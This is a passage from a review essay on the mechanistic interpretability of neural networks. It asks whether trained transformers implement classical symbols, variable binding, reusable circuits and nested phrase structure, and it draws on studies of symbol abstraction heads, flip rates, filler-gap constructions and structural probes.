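| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The differences are in the predicted direction, but the symbol abstraction heads clearly also carry some information about the words. When the model answered wrongly, the outputs of both kinds of symbolic head matched the grouping by symbol less closely, which suggests that a less abstract representation contributes to errors.

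A mixed output can still contain a purely abstract part. Yang and colleagues looked for one by training a probe to distinguish the two symbols, then testing it on texts that shared no words with the training texts. The probe was 98.6% accurate for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% accurate for symbolic induction heads, so some directions in the heads' output vectors encode the symbol in nearly the same way whatever the word is.

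Unfortunately, the task makes it hard to tell a symbol from a rule. The third word is an A whenever the rule is ABA and a B whenever the rule is ABB. What looks like the variable A could therefore be a code for the rule ABA as a whole, which would make it a switch with two settings. A variable should be more versatile than that. The A in ABA should also turn up in AAB and ABCA. Yang and colleagues did use some four-word patterns, but only to find out how symbolic induction heads select the words they attend to. (They seem to match words by place within the example more than by the preceding symbol.)

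They also found that the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two scores. A function vector is a compact code for a task that a model has inferred from examples, and adding it to the model's state can make the model perform that task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that such vectors refer to functions and do more than shift the model towards certain words. The overlap adds to the doubt because one would expect it if the heads encoded which rule to follow, although a pointer to a variable could also produce it.

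Function vectors also depend on how the examples are presented. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2026) compared function vectors for the same concept in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that they were nearly perpendicular. The codes from other heads were more stable and worked better when the format changed, while function vectors worked best when it stayed the same. The study used other tasks, so its results may not apply to ABA patterns. But Yang and colleagues trained and tested their probe on a single format, so the code they found may differ between a list and a question even if it is the same for every word.

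### When does an abstract code develop?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks with the same design and size as the smallest GPT-2, but only on a version of this task. Each text had one complete example and the first two words of another. Unlike the original GPT-2, these networks developed symbol abstraction heads. GPT-2's failure therefore can't be due to its design or size alone, and must have something to do with its training.

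Li and Webb measured how far a network depends on an abstract code. They averaged its vectors at the third word over 1,000 ABA texts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB texts. In a new text, they subtracted one average and added the other at every layer. The *flip rate* is the percentage of texts for which the network then gives the answer the opposite rule requires. Because the averages come from other words, a high flip rate means the network responds to a code shared by different words.

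They found that the flip rate depended on how varied the training data was:

| What varied in training | Least varied | Most varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of different texts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

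The effect of the number of training texts is the least surprising. Networks trained on 200 texts memorised them and failed on new ones, so they contained no general rule to find.

When every word had a fixed role, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then recognise the rule from the third word alone, without comparing it to the other words. If "cup" is always an A, an example that ends in "cup" must follow ABA. The networks scored near ceiling on new texts that kept these roles, but their flip rate was almost zero. A network can therefore perform well on material that resembles its training data without having an abstract code.

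Li and Webb measured that near-zero rate on texts in which the words had exchanged roles. It shows that the network had no code that carried over to words in new roles, but the network could still have coded the rule in a way that worked only for words in their usual roles.

Exchanging the roles also tests whether a network can handle familiar words in unfamiliar positions. When every word had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test. Networks with much larger vocabularies did well, even though they had never encountered any word in the role it now filled. This is some of the best evidence that a trained network can separate a rule from the words it learned the rule on. A large vocabulary presumably helps because learning to compare words is easier than learning thousands of separate facts about them.

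The 98% in the table compares with 5% for networks with 100 words and two rules. Neither group had words with fixed roles, so the conditions must have differed in some other way. The experiments on roles used vocabularies of 100 to 20,000 words and larger training sets, so vocabulary size or the length of training probably accounts for the difference.

Length of training matters when the vocabulary is small. Li and Webb took most of their measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With a 50-word vocabulary, the flip rate at that point was zero, and it rose sharply only after about 6.5 times as much training. The network had apparently learned a statistical solution that worked on new texts, and later replaced or supplemented it with an abstract one. A network with half a million parameters instead of 86 million had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate. Li and Webb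 suggest that this smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. The same answers can therefore come from different computations, both across networks and within one network as it trains.

### Rotation, and networks without attention

After recognising the rule, Li and Webb's networks apply it differently from large language models, seemingly without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. The vector at the end of the text contains both words of the unfinished example, with A in one subspace (a set of directions within the vector) and B in another. Over several layers, the network rotates the vector if the rule is ABA and doesn't rotate it if the rule is ABB, so that the right word ends up in the subspace that determines the output.

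Probing results support this account. Li and Webb trained probes on texts that followed one rule and tested them on texts that followed the other. In the first five of 12 layers, the probes always identified which word had a given symbol. In the last five, they always identified which word was the right answer, and the change took place in the two layers between.

Like the sign reversal that exchanges subject and object in a tensor product, the rotation is a good candidate for a structure-sensitive operation on a vector that holds two constituents at once. The result also means that we can't infer how a network will use a rule from finding an abstract code for it. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies would produce the other two kinds of head, but they haven't tested this.

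They did test whether the abstract code depends on transformer features that seem suited to symbols. One version gave each position its own weights in the components that process positions separately. Another used the same weights to compute queries, keys and values, which removes the usual separation between what a head matches and what it copies. Both had flip rates of 100%. A third version computed attention scores with a small network instead of a dot product, and its flip rate averaged about 90%.

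Li and Webb then trained a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each layer passes its numbers through weighted connections to the next. It has no attention, so it has no mechanism for looking up one position from another. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer, but its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. With fixed roles, it also behaved like the transformer, failing on exchanged roles when the vocabulary was small and succeeding when it was large.

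Li and Webb conclude that varied data drives the development of symbolic mechanisms and that no special architecture is necessary. Their experiments support this as measured by the flip rate. But Li and Webb admit that nobody knows how the perceptron does the task, and it may succeed because the task requires so little. The perceptron always receives five words in the same five positions. It only has to determine whether the third word matches the first or the second, then output the fourth or the fifth. To apply a rule to sentences, a network has to find the relevant words or phrases wherever they occur, and attention is useful because it can do this.

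The same pattern appeared in a second task. Networks read two pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", and had to give one person's attribute. Li and Webb swapped the average codes for the first and second pair, which are like the binding tags in pretrained models. The network switched to the other attribute every time if it had been trained on words that could be either names or attributes, but only 44% of the time if each word had always been one or the other. A perceptron again did as well as a transformer.

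### Following a chain of assignments

A variable in a computer program marks a place in a pattern, but it also has a name that other variables can refer to. For example, if a program contains the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", finding the value of z takes three steps, or hops, from z to q to b to 8.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs of this sort. Each had 16 assignments and a final question, with up to four hops between the question and the answer. The other assignments were distractors, and some of them branched off from the relevant chain. The network had never processed any other text. It learned in three phases:

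| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answered with a digit, more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | rose to 56% | Mostly gave the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rose to over 99.9% | Followed the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked so often because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

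To trace the final method, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from "b = 8" to "b = 3". They patched vectors from the changed run into the original one to find where the new number affected the answer. When the answer wasn't near the top of the program, the number moved along the chain. It passed from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next between layers 6 and 9, reached the variable in the question around layer 10, and then went to the output. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and the third hop, so the network reuses at least some of its machinery from step to step.

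Names and numbers also have separate subspaces. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions that encode numbers and 26 that encode variable names. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the predicted effect on the answer 92% of the time, compared with 87% for swapping only the name directions. They describe the residual stream as an addressable memory, with names as addresses and numbers as contents. This is closer to a classical variable than anything in the ABA task, because the network can change an address without changing its contents.

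A full record of the program was harder to find. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the values of all 26 variables from the vector at the end of each line, but even at the best layer the probes got only 31% of the assigned values right. They infer that the network tracks only the values it needs for the answer. But the question comes last, so the earlier lines are processed without any information about which chain will matter. The network may instead store different variables' values at different lines, in which case a probe that reads one vector would miss most of them.

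The network generalised well. A version trained with a tenth of the possible combinations of variable and number left out did about as well on those combinations as the original. The network also remained accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer was not on the first two lines, although it had trained on chains of no more than four.

The longest chains are weaker evidence than they seem, however. If those programs still had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 left only three others, and so at most three wrong numbers to choose from. The patching also doesn't explain the long chains. Wu and colleagues located hops in four layers, and in programs with four hops they lost track of the number partway along the chain. A 12-layer network can't devote a separate layer to each of 13 hops, so it must either combine several hops in one step or get some of these answers by other means.

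The network keeps the shortcut from the middle phase. When the answer is on the first line, the first layer still moves the number almost directly to the end of the text, without following the chain. This works for programs of the usual length, but accuracy in these first-line cases drops sharply when the program has fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. The general method operates alongside the shortcut and overrides it when necessary.

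Indifference to content is only half of the third condition, because a structure-sensitive operation must also respond to the right structure. The shortcut "Give the number on the first line" works the same way for every digit and variable name, but it depends on where a line is in the program and ignores which variable refers to which.

### Ignoring content and tolerating it

The other half of the condition is that an operation should work whatever fills the variables. Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule for deriving P from P&Q applies in the same way whatever P and Q stand for, just as a photocopier copies every page in the same way whatever is written on it. An operation can also work for almost any content but still be affected by it, as when a typist copies almost any text accurately but makes more mistakes with unfamiliar words.

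Some evidence suggests that language models are more like the typist. The symbol abstraction heads carry traces of the words they act on. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably implements "an approximate version of these computations". They thought this might explain content effects, where a language model reasons better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is the same. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) likewise describe the number variables they found in recurrent networks as graded. They also found that shallow transformers reached very different solutions.

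But traces of content in a vector matter only if something later in the network uses them. The flip rate is evidence on this, because Li and Webb's intervention exchanges the shared code and leaves everything specific to the word in place. If what remains had much influence on the choice of rule, the intervention should often have failed, but in networks with varied training data it almost always succeeded. For this task, those networks come close to ignoring content when they choose the rule. Nobody has run the same test on the large models, where the traces were found.

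One reason for caution is that a network can choose correctly between two rules even with an imprecise code. If the codes for ABA and ABB are far apart, a word can shift them considerably without changing the answer. The influence of content would show up only with many rules whose codes were closer together. Li and Webb's experiment with ten rules comes closer to such a test, although they describe the swap only for two rules that differ in their last word.

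These tests also used words chosen at random, which are seldom alike. An attention head detects a repeated word by comparing vectors, and similar words tend to have similar vectors. A pattern made of "cat" and "cats" might therefore be harder for a model than one made of "cup" and "tree", though a rule that depended only on form would treat both patterns the same. Testing models on similar words would be simple, and more demanding than adding more random words.

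All of Li and Webb's test words were also familiar from training, even when their roles were new. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) describes a stricter kind of test, in which a network learns a rule from one set of symbols and then has to apply it to symbols it has never processed. For example, it might learn from other words that print("…") outputs whatever is between the quotation marks, and then have to output "dog" for print("dog") without having trained on that word. Success would be strong evidence that the operation ignores content, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the network's vector for an untrained word is arbitrary, and even a classical machine can't apply a rule to a symbol it can't read.

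So the third condition has good support for simple rules. Trained networks can apply a rule to words in roles those words never had in training, and to combinations of names and numbers they never encountered. They do this using codes that researchers can swap with predictable results. It is still unclear whether the large language models strictly ignore content or only tolerate a lot of variation in it.

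### Beyond patterns and chains

Each variable in an ABA pattern stands for one word, but the classical argument also concerns sentences, where a variable may have to stand for a whole phrase. In "the girl loves the old man", the subject and object are phrases of different lengths, and an operation that finds the object has to return all of "the old man". The transformer that Smolensky and colleagues built by hand can do this, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and Webb tested whether trained networks have symbols that stand for whole phrases.

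Chains of assignments come closer to language, because the result of one step is the input to the next, and the network reuses some of its parts. But following a chain is easier than interpreting a nested sentence, because each step requires remembering only the current variable, not the steps that led to it. Interpreting "Bill thinks that John loves Mary" requires working out the inner sentence and then returning to the outer one, with the result as a part of it. The programs also assign only digits or other variables, so no variable has a structure as its value, as P does when it stands for "A or B or C" in the rule for P&Q.

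Millière and Buckner distinguish lexical generalisation, which puts familiar words in new places within familiar structures, from structural generalisation, which produces structures absent from training. Most of the successes here are lexical. The long chains are an exception, but they extend a structure only by repeating the same kind of line. A better test of variables would use phrases of any length as values, including phrases that contain other phrases, and check whether the network still moved each one as a unit.

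## Are the same internal parts reused across tasks and constructions?

A neural network can reuse constituents or components. It reuses a constituent if the same representation of John occurs in its representations of "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". It reuses a component if the same attention head, or the same set of weights, takes part in two different tasks. Only the reuse of constituents is constituency, because a component can take part in two tasks even if the representations it processes have no constituent in common.

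Whether a network reuses components is relevant to the third classical condition, that operations apply according to a structure's form, regardless of what fills it. If a network used one mechanism to find the object in questions and an unrelated one to find it in relative clauses, it would have separate special-purpose operations where a grammar has a general one.

### Subnetworks for parts of a task

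Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ran an early test of whether networks split a task into parts at all. In *Break It Down*, they trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In three of the images, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task with separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or with a single template for the combination.

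To test whether a trained network has separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", Lepori and colleagues froze its weights and searched for a small subset that could detect "inside" but not "touching". They then deleted that subset and tested what remained. If the detectors are separate, the damaged network should get worse at "inside" and stay fairly good at "touching". They ran the same tests for other pairs of visual properties, and for a small language model that had to check whether two words in a sentence agreed in number.

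In all 16 combinations of network, task and property, the isolated subnetwork was significantly better at its own property than at the other one. The deletion test gave a significant difference in only eight of them.

The deletion test deserves more weight than the search, because the search can produce a detector that the network never used. When Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks with random weights, they could still find subnetworks that detected one property and not the other. But deleting those subnetworks did not produce the expected pattern. The untrained image networks fell to chance on everything, and the untrained language networks often lost the wrong ability. So the trained networks often had separable parts, but by no means always.

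Each network had also learned only one task, so finding separable parts doesn't show that they are reused. Csordás and colleagues did look for reuse in a 2021 study that Lepori and colleagues cite. Subnetworks that solved one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on others, and Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks don't combine subroutines flexibly. Lepori and colleagues reply that the study never looked for a subnetwork that performs a specific operation, such as a general "repeat" that turns "jump twice" into two jumps.

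### One circuit for two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In the first, the model is given a statement that Matthew and Robert enjoyed themselves at school, followed by the unfinished sentence "Robert gave a ring to", which it should complete with "Matthew". In the second, it is given a description of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil.

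Merullo and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time to find those that mattered most for each task. The two circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) turned out to be similar:

1. Some heads detect that a word has occurred before: "Robert" in the first task, "pencil" in the second.
2. In the names task, inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "Robert". In the colours task, different heads pass on which object the question is about.
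3. Mover heads attend to one of the candidate words and copy it to the output.

Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%.

GPT2-Medium preferred the right name every time in the names task. In the colour task, it always chose one of the three colours in the question, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues intervened on three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Forcing all four to attend only to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%.

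The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers' edit to the inhibition heads specified which colours were wrong. The better evidence is that the downstream mover heads, which the researchers did not edit, attended less to those colours, as expected from the names circuit. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names.

### Is it only copying?

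This reuse may have a simpler explanation than constituent structure. Attention heads move information between positions, so any transformer that often has to repeat an earlier word will probably develop copying heads, whether or not it represents sentence structure. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its own experiments. Both of its tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared components might have been processing the answer rather than the evidence for it.

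Merullo and colleagues' other comparisons partly support this explanation. They analysed two more tasks, completing a date range with a later year and naming a country's capital.

| Circuit | Compared with | Shared components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later year | colours | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Later year | names | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Capitals | names and colours | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The low figures show that circuits need not overlap much. But the four components that the capitals circuit shared with the others were all mover heads, which deliver the final answer.

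A classicist can reply that copying is compatible with classical structure, since a machine that derives P from P&Q also copies P. Whether the copying is classical depends on how the machine selects what to copy. In the names task, the circuit selects the name that hasn't been repeated. That name, "Matthew", is also the indirect object, but Merullo and colleagues conclude that part of the circuit is a more generic procedure for choosing from a list of options. The selection doesn't depend on content, which meets half of the third condition, but it is based on repetition rather than grammar.

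The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were shared in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Many of the heads still had similar functions, so a large model may have several copying mechanisms and use different ones for different tasks. A count of shared heads can therefore underestimate how much two computations have in common.

### Questions, clefts and relative clauses

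Grammar provides a harder test of reuse. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is understood as the object of "liked" but comes earlier, leaving a gap after the verb. Linguists call this a filler-gap dependency, where "filler" means a displaced word or phrase rather than any element that occupies a role. The same relation occurs in relative clauses, in clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked", and in topicalisation, as in "Actually, the boy, the man liked". Many theories hold that these constructions share an underlying mechanism.

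Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for one in models from the Pythia family. They paired sentences like "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". After the first, the model should expect a full stop, and after the second, a word like "him". They then used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a direction a in the model's vectors and edits only that direction:

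new b = b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here b is a vector from the sentence without a gap, s is the corresponding vector from the sentence with one, and a is a unit vector. The edit replaces b's component along a with that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Training chooses a so that the edit makes the model expect a gap.

A direction learned from six constructions worked significantly better on a seventh than on either of two controls, at every position tested in single-clause sentences. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used ordinary sentences that also ended in either a full stop or "him", so a direction that merely favoured one of those outputs should have worked there too. Its weaker effect there makes shared answer processing an unlikely explanation.

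The sharing had limits:

- Edits worked less well between "who" and "what" sentences, even within one construction. The usual grammatical accounts make no such distinction.
- Embedded questions and relative clauses benefited less than other constructions from directions learned elsewhere. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions develop mechanisms of their own, which rarer ones borrow if they are similar enough.
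- Directions learned from single clauses did not transfer strongly to sentences with two. They worked up to the first verb, where the two kinds of sentence diverge, then failed and gradually recovered towards the second verb.

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) repeated the experiment on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. Scores near 0 mean the edit had no effect, and scores above 8 indicate a strong effect.

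| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The model developed a partly shared code, but only late in training. The effects were weak at 10 million words of training and became strong only after about 50 million, whereas children show sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months.

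The experiments are evidence for a general operation, or at least a general signal that an operation could use. Even perfect transfer would not show that constituents recur, because the direction encodes whether a gap is coming, and a single yes-or-no feature can do that without representing which word fills the gap.

### Same heads, same code?

Two constructions could produce similar vectors by different means, so Kumon and Yanaka (2026) examined individual components in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. They patched the attention heads of Pythia 1B and found that the same three mattered for all seven filler-gap constructions. These heads are in the early to middle layers and help carry information from the displaced word to the verb.

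Kumon and Yanaka found no common mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which are acceptable only in certain contexts. One can say "No student has liked any of the films" but not "The student has liked any of the films". Negation, questions and conditionals can all provide the right context, but the components that mattered varied between constructions. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that this is because the contexts depend on meaning as well as syntax.

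They also tested both methods on sentences with new vocabulary and new templates. Patching identified the same components. Distributed alignment search did not generalise, which suggests that the directions it learned were specific to the original vocabulary and templates. This weakens the earlier evidence for a shared code, because Boguraev and colleagues had used distributed alignment search on a narrower set of sentences.

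Patching doesn't fully replace that evidence. It copies a head's whole output, so it will detect a head that carries the relevant information in any form. Patching's success on new sentences shows that the model uses the same heads, but those heads could encode the information somewhat differently for each construction or vocabulary.

The three heads may not be specific to filler-gap dependencies either. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by up to 1.5 and tested the model on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Performance improved or held steady on nearly all the filler-gap patterns, including kinds they had not used to find the heads. It also improved on several other grammatical patterns, including verb agreement across an intervening phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Kumon and Yanaka think the heads may track hierarchical dependencies more generally.

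That would be close to what a classicist wants, a single operation that serves many constructions because they share a structure. But the heads could also be carrying forward whatever earlier information the verb depends on, while other components determine which information that is. Amplifying the heads would help in either case.

Shared components are evidence that a network doesn't learn each construction separately, but they are much weaker evidence that its architecture is classical. A non-classical network could also share components because this uses its weights efficiently, and a classical grammar could have a separate rule for each construction.

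### A subnetwork with two methods

A network can also use syntax and something else at once. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or logical formulas. In training, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, they modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

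The researchers then searched each trained network for a subnetwork that did better on the new sentences:

| Task | New position | Whole network | Subnetwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical formulas | indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation | subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The search used sentences of the new kind, but not the ones in the final test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the search itself, a risk that Lepori and colleagues' random networks illustrate. Still, the whole network apparently contained much of what it needed for indirect objects but did not use it consistently.

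Kumon and Yanaka erased syntactic information from every layer to find out how the subnetworks worked. When they erased all information about phrase boundaries, accuracy fell almost to zero, so the subnetworks depended on syntax. They then erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects. A fully compositional method should have failed on the indirect-object sentences without that information, but the subnetwork still got a fair number right. They conclude that the subnetwork combined syntactic features with a non-compositional method.

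This inference depends on the erasure being complete, but the technique removes only information that a linear probe could find. Kumon and Yanaka argue that little else can matter, because erasing all the phrase information was so damaging. That argument is weaker for the narrower erasure, since some information about indirect objects might have survived in another form.

In the subject sentences, by contrast, erasing information about phrases that modify subjects reduced accuracy almost as much as erasing all phrase information, so the correct answers seemed to depend on the relevant structure. Erasing information about phrases that modify direct objects improved accuracy, apparently because the subnetwork relied too heavily on the position in which it had learned about these phrases.

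Finding the right parts inside a network doesn't establish that the network relies on them. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about interpretability research in general. It cites a 2024 study by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a transformer's activations contained the variables needed for new combinations, but the transformer failed on those combinations until the researchers added a module that received the variables explicitly.

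Training data can change the balance between the two methods. In Kumon and Yanaka's translation networks, the non-compositional method developed early, while the syntactic one kept improving. When Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which relative clauses modified indirect objects, the whole network became about 40% more accurate on the indirect-object test. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when they erased information about phrases modifying indirect objects, so the network had learned to apply what it knew about one kind of modifier to another.

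## Do networks represent phrases within phrases?

In "The dog that the cat chased barked", the subject is the phrase "the dog that the cat chased", which contains a clause with its own subject and verb. A flat list of filler-role pairs can represent this sentence if "dog" has the role *subject noun* and "cat" has the role *subject of the relative clause on the subject*. But the list needs a new role for every position at every depth. If we add that a boy saw the cat, "boy" needs another role, and a system with a fixed set of roles will run out of them as the nesting gets deeper.

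A classical grammar avoids this problem because its rules apply to their own output. A noun phrase can consist of a smaller noun phrase and a relative clause, which can contain another noun phrase. The same rules therefore produce "the dog that the cat chased", "the dog that the cat that the boy saw chased", and so on without end, which makes a classical system productive. To match this, a network must represent a whole phrase as a unit that can go wherever a simple noun could, and join parts in the same way at every depth. It could represent phrases as units without joining them in the same way at every depth, for example by using separate machinery for each level.

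### Tree distances

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which tests whether a model's vectors encode the structure of a whole sentence. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) explains that the method uses dependency trees, in which a line connects each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of lines on the path between them. In the example above, "dog" and "barked" are five words apart but one line apart. "Cat" and "barked" are two words apart but three lines apart, because the path runs through "chased" and "dog".

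The probe is a matrix B, which training adjusts until

d(u, v) = ‖B(hᵤ − hᵥ)‖²

is as close as possible to the tree distance between words u and v. Here hᵤ and hᵥ are the model's vectors for the two words. A dependency tree has no separate node for a phrase, so even a good score on new sentences shows only that the vectors record which words belong together, not that the model represents "the dog that the cat chased" as a unit.

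Chen and Chin used these probes to look for information about clauses that tree distance leaves out. They compared questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The eater and the eating are one line apart in all three questions, so nothing in the probe's training should make the distance between them differ. But in all 13 open models tested, at most layers, the two words were closer together in the third question than in the first, and further apart in the second. The differences were modest, about 5–20% of the distance in the first question. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance in the second question, but word order can't explain the shorter distance in the third. Chen and Chin favour an explanation from Noam Chomsky's theory of phases, in which the grammar builds a sentence in chunks and closes off each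 chunk when it is complete. "He ate" is a complete clause with its own tense, so its parts should be closer together.

The forms "he" and "ate" might produce the same effect just by marking the words as subject and verb. To rule this out, Chen and Chin patched the representation of the verb that introduces the clause, such as "think" or "expect", without patching the clause's own words. In 8 of the 13 models, this patch moved the distance between the embedded subject and its verb and the distance between "what" and the embedded subject in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. Those models' representation of a clause apparently depends on its kind. But the patch changed distances measured by a probe, and Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behaviour relies on them.

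A behavioural study gives some reason to doubt that networks represent phrases within phrases. Chomsky proposed that a displaced word like "what" passes through the edge of each clause on its way to the front of the sentence. People find such sentences easier when a clause, rather than a noun phrase, separates the word from its original position, apparently because they use the clause's edge as a stopping point. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* found no such advantage in the predictions of three language models, and attributes this to reliance on shallow statistical cues. The models might still represent clauses without using their edges in this way.

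### Which words go together?

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models*, devised a test of phrase structure that doesn't mention grammar. They told people and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that John has a special way of speaking, and that for "She had an idea" he would say "she had". They then asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". Answering "We put together" means deleting the phrase "some orders", whereas answering "We put some" means deleting "orders together", which isn't a phrase.

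Both people and ChatGPT deleted whole phrases more often than chance. On sentences with the same structure and word order in English and Chinese, people did so 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese. ChatGPT did so 87% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese. A small recurrent network that had information about individual words and their positions, but no other training on language, did not delete whole phrases significantly more often than chance after one example. It needed about 50 examples to match people and ChatGPT.

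The choice of which phrase to delete also depended on how phrases fit inside one another. Suppose the example deletes a noun phrase directly inside a verb phrase, and the new sentence has "for the future" in that position. One could delete "the future", which is also a noun phrase, or the larger phrase "for the future", which has the same position in the tree as the phrase deleted in the example. In English, people and ChatGPT both favoured the larger phrase. In Chinese, both slightly favoured the noun phrase.

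Liu and colleagues then paired each test sentence with many examples and reconstructed a tree from the deletions. They illustrate the method with "John found the cat". Suppose that in 1,000 trials, participants delete "the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. A tree that puts "the cat" inside "found the cat" accounts for 97% of these deletions, while one that joins "John found" to "the cat" accounts for 56%.

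For both people and ChatGPT, the best trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions. Some of that fit is automatic, because the researchers chose each tree to match the deletions. But the trees resembled the ones linguists draw for the same sentences more closely than chance would predict.

This is good evidence that nested phrases influence a language model's behavior, but weaker evidence about how the model represents them. The recurrent network had learned almost nothing about language, so its failure doesn't rule out that ChatGPT relied on statistics about which kinds of words tend to occur together. ChatGPT also deleted phrases at rates well above chance in grammatical nonsense sentences, which makes it less likely that it relied on familiar combinations of particular words.

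### What the wider literature reports

Most research on syntax in language models finds evidence of syntactic knowledge. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025, with more than 3,000 results. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information from the models' vectors, most often from the middle layers. Of 140 studies that examined internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

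These percentages are based on what researchers concluded in each study, and positive results are easier to publish. They also cover much more than nesting, including parts of speech and agreement. When Graichen and colleagues compared models' accuracy across 113 languages, hierarchical structure was one of the categories with below-average scores, but the probing results showed no comparable differences between categories. So success with a probe is a poor guide to how well a model handles a phenomenon.

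Only 19% of the studies intervened on a model. The literature also concentrates on English and on BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. The review supports the claim that transformers encode a good deal of syntax, but offers little evidence on whether one operation builds phrases at every depth.

### Building trees from the bottom up

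Artificial languages allow a more direct test, because researchers know the correct tree for every sentence. They usually generate the sentences with a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing one symbol with others. One rule might replace the symbol for a sentence with the symbols for a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) summarises experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained 12-layer transformers on such languages. The networks developed attention heads that attend to phrase boundaries and gather information from a phrase's parts to represent the whole. The paper also shows how to construct a transformer that parses this way, with successive layers building larger phrases from smaller ones.

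This procedure resembles the inside algorithm, a standard method of parsing. For each stretch of text, the algorithm calculates the probability that each kind of phrase would produce it. It does this by applying the grammar to its results for shorter stretches, as the classical account requires. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) cites two studies that found that transformers approximate the inside algorithm.

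*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) examined how such a procedure develops during training. Each sentence started as one symbol. In each of three rounds, every symbol was replaced by two or three new ones, which produced sentences of 8 to 27 tokens with 1,872 possible tree shapes. The transformer had to predict the last token. In the test sentences, every symbol split in three, which happens in only about one sentence in 8,000 when the two kinds of split are equally likely.

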